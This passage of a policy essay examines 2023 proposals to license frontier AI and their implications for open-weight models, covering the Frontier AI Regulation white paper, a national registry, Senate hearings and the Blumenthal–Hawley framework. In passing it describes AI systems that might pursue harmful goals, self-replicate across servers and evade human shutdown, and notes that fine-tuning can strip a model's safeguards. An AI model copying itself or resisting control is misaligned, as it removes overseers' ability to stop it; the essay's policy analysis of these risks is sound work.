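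The example chatbot for that level is very weak. GPT-4 already showed far more knowledge of biology in 2023, yet the authors did not believe that any deployed model posed severe risks. Models like GPT-4 seem to fall between the first two examples, and the white paper does not say where one level ends and the next begins. A cautious regulator would probably have put many new frontier models at the "notable uncertainty" level, if only because tests cannot cover everything a model might do.

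A model's risk level could change after release. The paper suggests repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and before any large update. If the risk had risen, the developer would have to tighten the restrictions. This requirement and most of the safeguards for models with some severe risks assume that the developer still controls the model.

### What the white paper says about weights

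Anderljung and colleagues do not propose a general ban on open weights. They "believe that open-sourcing AI models can be an important public good." They note that it lowers the cost of using advanced AI and lets academics study larger models than they otherwise could, which helps the public hold developers to account. But they think frontier models may need stricter handling than smaller or less capable ones.

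"Frontier AI Regulation" draws an analogy with cybersecurity. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program will often keep it secret for a while, so that the company can prepare a patch before criminals learn of it. The paper suggests a similar embargo on open-sourcing potentially dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible".

The analogy makes clear that the delay is meant to be temporary, but it gives less guidance on when the delay should end. A software embargo can end once a patch removes the flaw, but no patch can remove a dangerous ability from copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The nearest equivalent would be a defense somewhere else, such as having DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, which the paper also recommends. It would be much harder to tell when such defenses were good enough than when a software flaw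 had been patched. The word "demonstrably" seems to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also suggests restricting "the transfer of model weights to high risk parties" at the "notable uncertainty" level, along with careful monitoring. If no clear evidence of severe risk appeared within a set period, for example 12 months, the model could move to the "no severe risk" level. The paper does not define a high-risk party or discuss whether publishing weights counts as a transfer, though publishing makes them available to everyone, including high-risk parties.

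The monitoring period is meant to find out whether new techniques make the model more dangerous. But if outsiders have only hosted access during that year, they can't try everything that someone with the weights could. A year without incidents would therefore be good evidence that the hosted version was safe, but weaker evidence that an open release would be.

*Frontier AI Regulation* argues most directly against early publication when it discusses withdrawing a model. It says developers should have "the legal and technical ability to quickly roll back deployed models", and suggests that one way to keep that ability is to hold off on open-sourcing a model until it appears safe enough. In a footnote, it describes being able to change a model's availability after release as a key reason for structured access.

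They concede that this has a downside for users. People should avoid building a service on a frontier model if the model's sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, unless they have a robust way to deal with losing it. A hospital might reasonably prefer open weights for this reason, since nobody can take away a copy that it runs itself.

### The 10^26 threshold and the problem of definition

Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is too vague for a law. They consider alternatives in an appendix and find none fully satisfying. A legal definition should cover only models that might really be dangerous, and a developer should be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply. These aims conflict because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities in advance.

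The appendix uses the figure of 10^26 FLOP in two ways. The first is as a trigger: a regulator would treat any foundation model trained with more compute as potentially dangerous. The second is to exempt everything below that threshold, to reassure academics and small developers. The exemption is the more modest use, since it leaves open what should happen to models above the threshold.

"Frontier AI Regulation" also suggests lowering the compute threshold as algorithms improve, using a formula based on new models' scores on standard tests, much as US law adjusts dollar amounts for inflation. Another option is to regulate only models likely to outperform the best model already known to be safe. This would stay up to date automatically, but a model trained with less compute might still be more dangerous because of better algorithms or data. To judge that, a regulator would need information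 that developers treat as highly sensitive.

The authors did not all agree on how to define frontier AI. Some preferred to define it as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown those capabilities to be dangerous. The term "foundation model" is also hard to apply, because it depends on how broad the training data and uses are. The paper's definition leaves out narrow systems, however harmful. In one experiment, researchers asked a drug-discovery program for toxic molecules and got over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The authors thought more targeted laws should cover such systems.

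The appendix also suggests minimal requirements for open-sourcing models that used one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold. This could address the loophole in which somebody downloads a model from just below the threshold and trains it past that point. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the requirements could reach down to 10^24, which would still have left out the largest LLaMA model. Within that range, they would apply to a developer that published its model's weights but not to one that only hosted an identical model. The appendix doesn't specify what the requirements would be.

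### The authors' own worries

Anderljung and colleagues list several risks of their scheme, including that licensing "could have the effect of centralizing power with the companies licensed". To counter this, they want governments to be able to act against abuses of market dominance and to support wide access to low-risk, beneficial systems. But open weights also limit the power of dominant companies, and the scheme would restrict the release of weights for the most capable models.

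Another concern is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside those companies. The paper suggests consulting academics and civil society, rotating regulators between roles, and making them wait before taking industry jobs. It also warns that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to decide who may build AI.

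Developers might also move to countries with looser rules. "Frontier AI Regulation" proposes regulating which models people in a country can use, since companies will still want to sell there. That should work fairly well for hosted products, but it is less convincing for weights that somebody abroad publishes for free.

The scheme assumes that building a frontier model takes a great deal of money and compute. "Frontier AI Regulation" says that if millions of people could build one, governments might need to concentrate on regulating how models are used and defending against dangerous uses.

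### A registry instead of a license

Less than a week later, on 12 July, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a smaller first step. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, was also one of the white paper's 24 authors and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the article. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

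They argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and so couldn't yet judge what rules were needed. They proposed that developers register any model above a threshold based on size and capability, set "near and slightly above" GPT-4. An office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the US registry at first. Existing laws, such as those on export controls, might allow some progress without a new act of Congress.

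Developers would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. These descriptions would be confidential, whereas the draft EU AI Act of the time called for a public database. Developers would not hand over the weights or the training data. Safety tests would not be required, at least at first.

The registry would still have had considerable power. Hadfield and colleagues wanted to make it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services, so customers would ask developers for proof of registration. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information could lose its registration, and with it the right to operate the model. The scheme fits the usual meaning of registration, because a developer that told the truth would not need anyone's approval. But a government that later wanted to require licenses would already have a list of models and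 a ban on using any model not on it. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" toward licensing where policymakers saw a need for it.

This was probably the academic proposal most permissive of open weights. A developer could register a model and then publish it if export controls and other laws allowed it. But the article raises the danger of powerful models becoming widely available to North Korea or Russia, and one purpose of the registry was to help officials enforce export controls, so the registry might have led to limits on publication later.

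The ban on unregistered models would have been hard to apply to downloaded copies, since officials would have to find the users of a deregistered model one by one. The article also doesn't address what happens when someone fine-tunes a registered model and shares the new version. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, including Hadfield, later expanded the idea into a proposal for national registries, under which developers would report a model before deploying it publicly.

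### Bengio and colleagues on exceptionally capable systems

In October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) went further than the registry, but only for certain future systems. They called it a short consensus paper. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, and their 22 co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, several researchers based in China, and Hadfield again. None of them listed an AI company as an affiliation, so the suspicion that companies were designing their own license has less force here.

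The paper focuses on autonomous AI systems, which can plan, act in the world and pursue goals. It warns that such a system might end up with harmful goals, through malice or by accident, and that people might then be unable to stop it. The system could, for example, copy itself across servers like a computer worm. This reason for licensing is different from concern about the spread of dangerous tools. A model that might escape its developer's control can be dangerous before anyone releases it, so a deployment license would come too late.

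For frontier models in general, Bengio and colleagues ask for registration, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and monitoring of model development and supercomputer use. Regulators would get access to advanced systems before deployment to test for abilities such as hacking or self-replication. Developers and owners would be legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Bengio and colleagues also want to spare small, predictable models and academic research from undue bureaucracy.

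The proposal would limit licensing to "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that could get around human control. Governments "must be prepared to license their development" and to pause it if worrying capabilities appear. They should also be ready to require access controls and security strong enough to keep out hackers working for other states. These measures would last until adequate protections were ready.

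The paper doesn't mention open source or model weights in this passage, and "access controls" could refer to the people who use a model or to the employees who can reach its files. Under either reading, developers couldn't publish weights while the conditions are in force, because posting weights online is incompatible with protecting them from foreign intelligence services. This is stricter than anything Anderljung and colleagues say about weights in general, but it resembles their rule for models with severe risks, and it applies to a narrower class of systems. The phrase "be prepared to" also stops short of calling for immediate licensing.

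Bengio and colleagues wanted AI companies to make "if-then" commitments to cover the time before regulation arrived. A company would state in advance which safety measures it would take if its model turned out to have a particular dangerous capability.

### From Principles to Rules and later work

By 2024 several companies had adopted policies of this kind. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which shares some authors with the white paper, considers how precise the law should be. It compares two ways of writing requirements. A principle might state that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a rule would specify exactly which test a developer must run and how. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality.

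They recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision, and adding more rules as knowledge improves. They argue that the risks were still poorly understood, many safety practices were new, and developers knew more than regulators about how to make models safe. But developers' interests also differ from the public's, so the government couldn't simply trust them. Regulators would need the power to obtain information and correct bad practices, and might even station staff permanently in companies' offices. The authors say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more detailed rules.

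Schuett and colleagues are neutral on licensing. They list a license as one measure that a government could apply in advance, alongside compulsory insurance and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. They expect that governments will need several measures together, but they "do not take a stand" on which are best. The 2023 paper was more favorable to licensing but had not firmly recommended it either, so this is a change of emphasis more than a reversal.

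The recommendation would nevertheless affect how a license worked. An official deciding whether a model was "safe and secure" would have much more discretion than one checking test results against a fixed standard. An open-weight developer might be able to persuade the official that its release was safe, but it would have less idea beforehand of what evidence would be enough.

The paper does not discuss publishing weights at any length, but it does consider their theft, which would let criminals bypass a model's safeguards for a small fraction of what it cost to train. The authors think security rules could already be moderately specific, because national security experts know a lot about protecting valuable secrets. They would keep the requirements for preventing misuse abstract, but their examples include steps a host can take, such as restricting access, reviewing records of use and being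 ready to withdraw a model quickly.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) return to the definition problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The white paper had left open whether to license companies or activities. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, lawmakers would no longer have to predict which training run would produce a dangerous model. But the law might then treat two equally capable open-weight models differently because one came from a large company and the other from a small one.

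## The July 2023 Senate hearing and the senators' letter to Meta

Blumenthal and Hawley took up open weights before they had a licensing plan of their own. On 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman testified to the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), they wrote as its leaders to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk of the release and what it had done since.

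### The letter of 6 June

The senators mainly complained that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread, given how little it had done to protect the files. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They found no sign of a meaningful risk assessment in Meta's published documents, and contrasted these with the longer safety documentation OpenAI had published for its hosted models.

They also accused Meta of doing little to make LLaMA refuse harmful requests. They said LLaMA would write a note in which someone pretends to be the reader's son and asks for money to get out of trouble, while ChatGPT would refuse. The comparison was a little unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product that OpenAI had trained to turn down such requests, while LLaMA was the kind of raw model from which developers build chatbots. Still, anyone who downloaded LLaMA had few safeguards to remove.

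The senators had less evidence of actual harm. People had used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations on the app, and the senators found it "easy to imagine" that spammers would adopt it. Their strongest example was Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women. They acknowledged that criminals had also misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and fraud. They favored hosted access because a host can respond to such abuse, but they limited this argument to "this stage of technology's development".

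Blumenthal and Hawley saw value in openness. They accepted that researchers can do things with a full model that they cannot do with GPT-4, which they can use only through an interface, and that outsiders can help find and fix a model's flaws. They also warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies could stifle competition and entrench the largest technology firms.

The letter ended with nine questions for Meta to answer by 15 June. Several were about the release itself, such as how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the copies. Others were about whether Meta had trained its models on its users' personal data. Two questions were closer to the later debate over licensing. The senators asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted "sandbox", and whether it had a policy for keeping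 some models from the public, for example because of their size or their skill at particular tasks. The first is structured access and the second is a threshold for release, although the senators used neither term and did not propose to require either.

Meta does not seem to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw the letter as a veiled threat and feared that such pressure could become a way of "regulating open source without formally regulating open source". That is a strong description of a list of questions, but the senators were preparing legislation and reminded Meta that it was already under a Federal Trade Commission consent decree.

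Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that withholding LLaMA would have done little to reduce risk. He told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It was also only about three times the size of GPT-NeoX, which a volunteer collective had already published, and an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since released a better model. This was a fairly good argument by June, but it is a weaker defense of Meta's decision in February, when the Emirati model was not yet available.

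### Llama 2

A week after the letter, VentureBeat relayed a report by The Information that Meta was preparing the next version of LLaMA for commercial use. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, a week before the senators' next hearing. Meta (2023) published the weights of both a raw version and one tuned for conversation, free for research and commercial use, instead of moving to hosted access as the senators may have hoped. It no longer limited the model to approved researchers.

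Meta argued that openness was safer as well as fairer, because developers and researchers everywhere could stress-test the models and help fix problems, and small companies could use tools they could never have afforded to build. Meta said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA. It told Axios that open models could benefit everyone, "not just a handful of big companies" (*Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use*, 2023). Axios pointed out that Meta was a big company too, and expected to gain from other people's improvements. Fortune (2023) found that the terms required any organization with more than 700 million monthly users to get a license from Meta, which let Meta shut out its largest rivals.

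Meta had a commercial motive, but it had also dealt with much of what the senators had criticized. Its staff and outside testers had red-teamed the conversational models, meaning they had tried to provoke bad behavior from them. It published the models' known shortcomings, a guide to responsible use and a list of forbidden uses. Its claim about public testing is persuasive for finding flaws but less so for fixing them, since people can keep using the old version. A list of forbidden uses also does little to stop someone who means to break it. Meta confined its argument to "today's AI models" and did not say what it would do with a more dangerous one.

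Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" for the release and offered Llama 2 on its Azure cloud, less than two months after Brad Smith proposed licensed data centers for highly capable models. Meta also optimized Llama 2 to run locally on Windows, which would not be possible for a model that had to stay in a licensed data center. Microsoft presumably did not think Llama 2 was capable enough to need one.

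### What the three witnesses wanted

Blumenthal opened the 25 July hearing by saying he wanted it to lead to "real laws, enforceable laws". According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he listed rules he thought both parties could support: a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, independent testing and audits, limits on certain uses, and more transparency. He also wanted a new agency. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies had made at the White House the previous Friday, but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

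Hawley was more worried about corporate power. He said "the true nightmare" would be a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI, and he questioned Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about Google's stake in the company. A license that kept the most capable models on a few companies' servers could make that outcome more likely, and Hawley did not explain how he would reconcile licensing with limiting corporate power.

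*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) called for "a rigorous battery of safety tests" that new models would have to pass during development and before release. Amodei suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the tests. At the hearing he said he would accept either a new agency or an existing one, as long as it acted fast. He did not use the word "license" for his proposal, but it would work much like a deployment license, since a developer could not release a model that failed. The tests during training would also work partly like a development license. He accepted that the standards might slow AI development substantially.

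Amodei stressed the danger of biological weapons. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply the specialized knowledge that an attacker cannot find in textbooks or on Google. They found that 2023 models could fill in some of the missing steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that models could fill in all of them within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

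He based that forecast partly on three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was rising two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, those rates give roughly a 6- to 20-fold increase a year, or about 30- to 400-fold over two years. They made it likely that models would become much more capable, but they didn't show which abilities would appear or when. The direct evidence was Anthropic's own study, which Amodei described only in outline, offering senators a private briefing. There are good reasons not to publish such findings in detail, but without the details outsiders had to take the result largely on trust.

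In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio asked for much wider controls: licenses for both companies and people with access to highly capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and independent audits. He compared access to powerful AI with flying a passenger jet, which the law allows very few people to do. He also wanted to use criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities.

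He was worried about misuse, and noted that non-experts had already got GPT-4 to give advice on designing pandemic pathogens, even though the model was hosted. But he gave at least as much attention to loss of control, the concern behind the paper he wrote with Hinton and others that October. At the hearing he estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. He mentioned calculations but did not present them, so the figure is best treated as a guess.

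Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, supported licensing but put more emphasis on removing bad systems from the market. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described licensing providers and registering hardware, software and possibly large training runs as "a prerequisite for effective regulation". He did not think this had to be onerous, writing that a new restaurant needs about ten permits and that about 50,000 restaurants open in the United States every year.

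Under Russell's rules, a company would have to withdraw a system that copied itself, broke into other computers, defamed real people or helped someone make a biological weapon. At the hearing he said the system should stay off the market until the company could show that it would never do so again. He expected the threat of going out of business to make companies invest in understanding their models. The defamation rule was very demanding, because chatbots of the time often invented facts about people. Russell cited ChatGPT's false stories about a law professor and an Australian mayor, so his rule, read literally, would probably have removed ChatGPT from the market.

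Russell also wanted every provider to include an effective way to shut down a system and any copies it had made of itself. A developer that published its weights could include a shutdown mechanism, but users could remove it.

### Three answers on open release

Near the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked about open source directly. He called it "a complicated issue", repeated the example of Stable Diffusion and mentioned the letter to Meta. He acknowledged that Meta had documented its safety work more fully for Llama 2 but suspected that business decisions were driving the company's agenda.

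Amodei would have restricted only large models. He said that open source was good for most of science, and that small and medium-sized AI models had risks but were not seriously dangerous. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he thought the open models released so far had "relatively limited" risks, and he was not sure that he objected to them. He worried about the next two to three years, as open models grew. He said a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights. He also thought "open source" was a misleading name for releases by corporations that spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

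Amodei thought there might be ways to release a model that made its safeguards harder to remove, and he wanted to challenge the advocates of openness to find them. He was not calling for a permanent ban. Under his testing regime, a developer that found such a method could presumably have published even a large model. His company kept its weights private, so the rule would not have hurt it, but that does not make his description of the technical problem wrong.

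Bengio would have given more of the decision to the government. Earlier in the hearing, when the senators asked about election disinformation, he had suggested that companies stop releasing large pretrained models, because anyone can cheaply fine-tune one to act as an internet troll. His later answer was more nuanced. He expected companies to disagree about what counts as dangerous, so he wanted the government to define it, keep the definition up to date, and ensure that somebody carefully evaluated future releases beforehand. He said that only a tiny minority of open-source code would be affected.

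In his written testimony, Bengio proposed that only people and organizations with a license should have access to trained models "beyond a critical threshold of competency" and to their source code. Neither Altman nor Smith had addressed this point so plainly. The rule would have made it unlawful to publish the weights of such a model for anyone to download, but license holders could still have shared them with each other. A licensed university could have run the model on its own computers, which a rule requiring hosted access would not allow. Bengio did not say where the threshold should be.

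Bengio also saw the danger Hawley had described. He wanted a large share of the license holders to be organizations bound to spread the benefits of AI, either because they were publicly funded or because they had a duty to serve the public good. This would have kept a handful of companies from holding all the licenses, though the government would still have decided who got one.

Russell said he agreed with the other two and added a point about liability after release. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company. He thought open-source developers should start considering whether they might be liable in the same way. He also wanted investigators to be able to trace a harmful output to the model that produced it and find out where that model came from. Liability would not require developers to get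 permission before publishing, but it might have deterred Meta, which has a lot of money to lose. It would be much less likely to deter an anonymous group or a developer abroad.

Bengio also used a nuclear comparison, quoting Geoffrey Hinton's question about whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs. Such comparisons assume that the models are extremely dangerous, which was the point in dispute. They fit the future systems the witnesses expected much better than they fit LLaMA, whose risks even Amodei thought were limited.

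Russell was the most doubtful that any rule could contain weights once they were public. He wrote that the spread of open-source models would make enforcement increasingly difficult, and that policing the spread of software seemed "essentially impossible". His long-term solution was to control the hardware. Few factories can make advanced chips, so governments could require computers to check each program before running it. The computer might at first check for the digital signature of an authorized producer, and later for a mathematical proof that the program was safe. This could in principle stop people from running weights they had already downloaded, which none of the licenses proposed that spring could do. But it would mean replacing much of the world's hardware and deciding who may write software for it, which is far more intrusive than licensing a few AI companies.

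None of the witnesses came from a company that was publishing its most capable models, so nobody at the hearing made Meta's case. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

### The witnesses' time horizons

The witnesses' forecasts differed more than Blumenthal suggested when he told them that they all seemed to agree that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's figure of two to three years was for biological misuse, and he expected truly autonomous systems to take somewhat longer. Bengio replied that the uncertainty was large and that superhuman AI could take a few years or a couple of decades. Russell gave no date, but he thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AI as capable as people, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still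 missing.

Amodei's forecast was the most specific. He told Hawley to "really target 2025, 2026", with some chance of 2024, and the three-year period he gave ended in July 2026. Even with these dates, the forecast is hard to assess. It concerned what models would be able to do without adequate safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not refute it. A high score on a biology exam would not confirm it either, because the forecast covered every missing step in making a weapon, and some of those require laboratory skill.

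His growth rates also left out the computing a model does when it answers. That computing later became an important source of progress, so his method would have tended to underestimate how fast models improved. His comparison of hosted and open models has held up and agrees with the findings on misuse that the IISD summarized in 2026.

Bengio's forecast for human-level AI extends to the early 2040s, so it is still open. He was most worried that it might arrive within about five years, by mid-2028, because he thought scientists and regulators would probably need much longer than that to prepare. A legislator who took the whole range seriously would have had to write a license that could start almost immediately and still make sense twenty years later. Bengio proposed an agency that could keep changing the rules, since Congress could not know in 2023 what they should be even a year or two later.

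## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley published their own licensing plan, the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, on 8 September 2023, about six weeks after the July hearing. Despite its name, it was an outline, not a bill. *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2023) described it as a set of principles for "upcoming legislative efforts" and quoted Blumenthal calling it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections.

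The two senators issued the framework as leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. It is about 500 words long and has five headings: licensing, legal accountability, national security, transparency, and consumer protection. It does not mention weights or open source, although the senators had written to Meta about leaked weights three months earlier.

### Who would need a license

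The framework covers companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and companies that develop "models used in high-risk situations (e.g., facial recognition)".

Naming GPT-4 made the plan stricter than most earlier ones, including Altman's, which exempted existing models. Blumenthal and Hawley would have required OpenAI to get a license even though GPT-4 had been available for almost six months. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, liked this feature and urged lawmakers in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) to write licenses for models like GPT-4 into law.

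The rule for high-risk uses is awkward for open weights because a publisher's need for a license would depend on what others did with the model after its release. A company that sells a facial recognition service knows what its model is for, but one that publishes a general image model may never learn that a police department has adapted it to recognize faces.

It is also unclear whether the senators wanted licensing or registration. The heading refers to a "licensing regime", but the sentence below it only requires companies to "register with an independent oversight body". The next sentence lists conditions for licensing. The most likely reading is that companies would have to do both, as the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *Oversight of AI* (2023), because conditions would make little sense if the body had to accept everyone who registered. But the senators did not write that the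 body could refuse, suspend or revoke a license, a power Altman had asked for in May.

### The conditions and the oversight body

To get a license, a developer would have to describe its models to the oversight body and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (broadly, control over the data a company collects and uses), and reporting harmful incidents.

These conditions require a company to have certain programs, but the framework does not specify what results the programs must produce. Amodei had proposed in July that a model should have to pass safety tests before release. Under the framework, read literally, a company could run a good testing program, discover that its model was dangerous, and release it anyway without breaking a stated condition. The senators presumably did not intend this, and a bill could easily have fixed it, though somebody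 would have had to decide what counted as a pass.

An open-weight developer could have met most of the conditions, as Meta's testing of Llama 2 suggests. Reporting incidents would have been harder. When something goes wrong, a host can check its own records, but a developer that has published its weights mostly has to rely on reports from users, researchers and journalists.

The oversight body could audit "companies seeking licenses", but the senators did not specify whether it could keep auditing them once they had a license. It would work with other enforcers, and the senators suggested considering an enforcement role for state attorneys general, an office both had held. The body would also report on technological developments and on AI's economic effects, such as lost jobs. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture, which had worried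 Anderljung and colleagues.

### Liability, exports and transparency

The rest of the framework is not about licensing, but some of it could have restricted open weights more than the license would.

Blumenthal and Hawley wanted both the oversight body and private citizens to be able to sue AI companies when "their models and systems" invaded privacy, violated civil rights or caused other legally recognized harm. They also wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not apply to AI. That section of a 1996 law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

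The framework would make AI companies liable for harms caused by "their" models, but it is unclear whether that includes open-weight models that someone else has modified. If somebody fine-tuned Llama 2 to produce fake pornography of a real woman, she could argue that it was still Meta's model, and Meta could argue that the person who altered it had made a new one. The senators wanted victims to be able to sue "companies and perpetrators", so they may have meant both to be liable. A company that hosted its own model could respond to such a suit by blocking the user and patching the model. A developer that had released its weights would remain exposed for as long as copies circulated, and this risk might have discouraged releases even without a rule against them. Depending on how Congress worded the change to Section 230, sites that store other people's models, such as Hugging Face, might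 also have lost some protection from lawsuits.

The framework comes closest to regulating weights directly in its passage on national security. Congress would use tools such as sanctions and export controls to restrict "the transfer of advanced A.I. models" to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries that commit gross human rights violations. Sending weights to a laboratory in Beijing would clearly be a transfer, but the senators did not specify whether posting them on a public website would count as a transfer to every country where people can download them. If it would, nobody could legally publish an advanced model, even with a license. The senators also did not define "advanced".

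The transparency rules are more favorable to openness. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to the data they need to evaluate its performance. Publishing the weights would help with that evaluation, but the framework doesn't require it. The oversight body would also keep a public database of models and serious incidents, whereas Hadfield and colleagues had proposed a confidential registry.

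Providers would have to watermark AI-generated deepfakes or disclose them by other technical means. This is a reasonable duty for a hosted image generator, but users who run an open one themselves can often switch the watermark off, and anyone making a malicious deepfake has a good reason to.

The consumer rules have the least to do with weights, because they apply to whichever company uses AI to make a decision about somebody. That company would have to tell people that AI was involved and let them ask for a human review, whether it rented the model or downloaded it. The senators called these protections "safety brakes", but Brad Smith had used that term in May for controls that could shut down an AI system running a power grid.

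### What the framework left undefined

It is hard to tell from the framework whether Meta would have needed a license for Llama 2, which it had released seven weeks earlier, or what a license would have required Meta to do.

Llama 2 was a general-purpose model but weaker than GPT-4, so whether it would have needed a license depended on the meaning of "sophisticated". The senators did not define the word with a compute threshold, a list of dangerous capabilities or a test score. A regulator could have used GPT-4 as the minimum and exempted Llama 2, or treated GPT-4 as one example among many and included both.

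If Llama 2 did count, Meta would have had to test it before "deployment", a term the framework does not define. If deployment includes publishing weights, Meta could have published them only once it had finished its tests. If it means running a service, Meta could have argued that posting the files was not deployment and that its customers were the ones deploying the model.

There is some support for each reading. The transparency section requires developers to give information to "companies deploying systems", which suggests that the deployer is often not the developer. But the licensing section makes developers responsible for testing, and it would be strange if they could avoid that duty by handing the model to others untested. The second argument is stronger, though a company could plausibly have argued the first.

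It is similarly unclear whether a company would need the license before developing a model or only before deploying it. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that the senators would restrict work on models like GPT-4 to licensed companies, which amounts to a development license. The phrase about companies "developing" such models is consistent with that. But the only test in the conditions comes before deployment, which suggests a deployment license.

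The senators also did not say who would be responsible for modified copies of a model. If a startup fine-tuned Llama 2 and published the result, the startup might have needed its own license, Meta's license might have covered both versions, or nobody might have been responsible. Requiring a license for every modified copy would have overwhelmed the oversight body, because people were already sharing many modified copies of open models. Letting the original license cover them all would have defeated the purpose of licensing, since fine-tuning can remove the safeguards that the developer tested.

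Finally, the framework has no explicit exemption for research or open source, but it may exempt some developers by accident because it applies to "companies". The volunteer collective that published GPT-NeoX was not obviously a company, and neither is a university. A bill that kept this wording would have regulated Meta while leaving out some groups much less able to test their models.

A short commentary from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, raised a more basic problem. To license AI developers, the government first has to define the "key elements of AI safety, responsibility, and harm" they should address before releasing a product. CSET was open to licensing. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to check how people use AI and to license AI software.

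CSET suggested starting with its work on the AI Incident Database, a collection of cases where AI has caused or nearly caused harm. The database would be a good basis for licensing facial recognition, since regulators could study past mistakes and require developers to avoid them. It would be much less useful for the dangers that had led Altman and Amodei to call for licensing, such as help with biological weapons, because the aim there is to prevent the first case. The framework's two kinds of license would therefore probably have needed different standards. CSET was also looking at market incentives and legal liability as ways to make companies put people's well-being ahead of profit.

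### Smith's license to deploy

The subcommittee discussed the framework on 12 September with Smith of Microsoft; Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University; and William Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models. Blumenthal said he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" and invited criticism.

In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and supported its licensing regime, which resembled his own blueprint from May. At the hearing, he said licensing was indispensable for some high-risk cases but not sufficient for all of them. The FDA, for example, would still approve new drugs and would have to learn to assess the AI in them.

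According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it. Smith answered that it should "mostly" be a license to deploy, though developers might also have to tell an authority when a large training run began and ended.

Ossoff then asked whether Microsoft would need a license to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model itself would need one before OpenAI could offer it to Microsoft. Smith said it was more the latter. He compared the model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration certifies before United Airlines can fly it.

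Smith's aircraft comparison was clearer than anything in the framework. It implied that the original developer would need approval for a finished model. But the comparison is a poor guide to modified copies, because airlines do not normally rebuild an aircraft's wings after delivery, while altering a model is one of the main reasons to download it. Smith did not say whether a fine-tuned model would need a new certificate.

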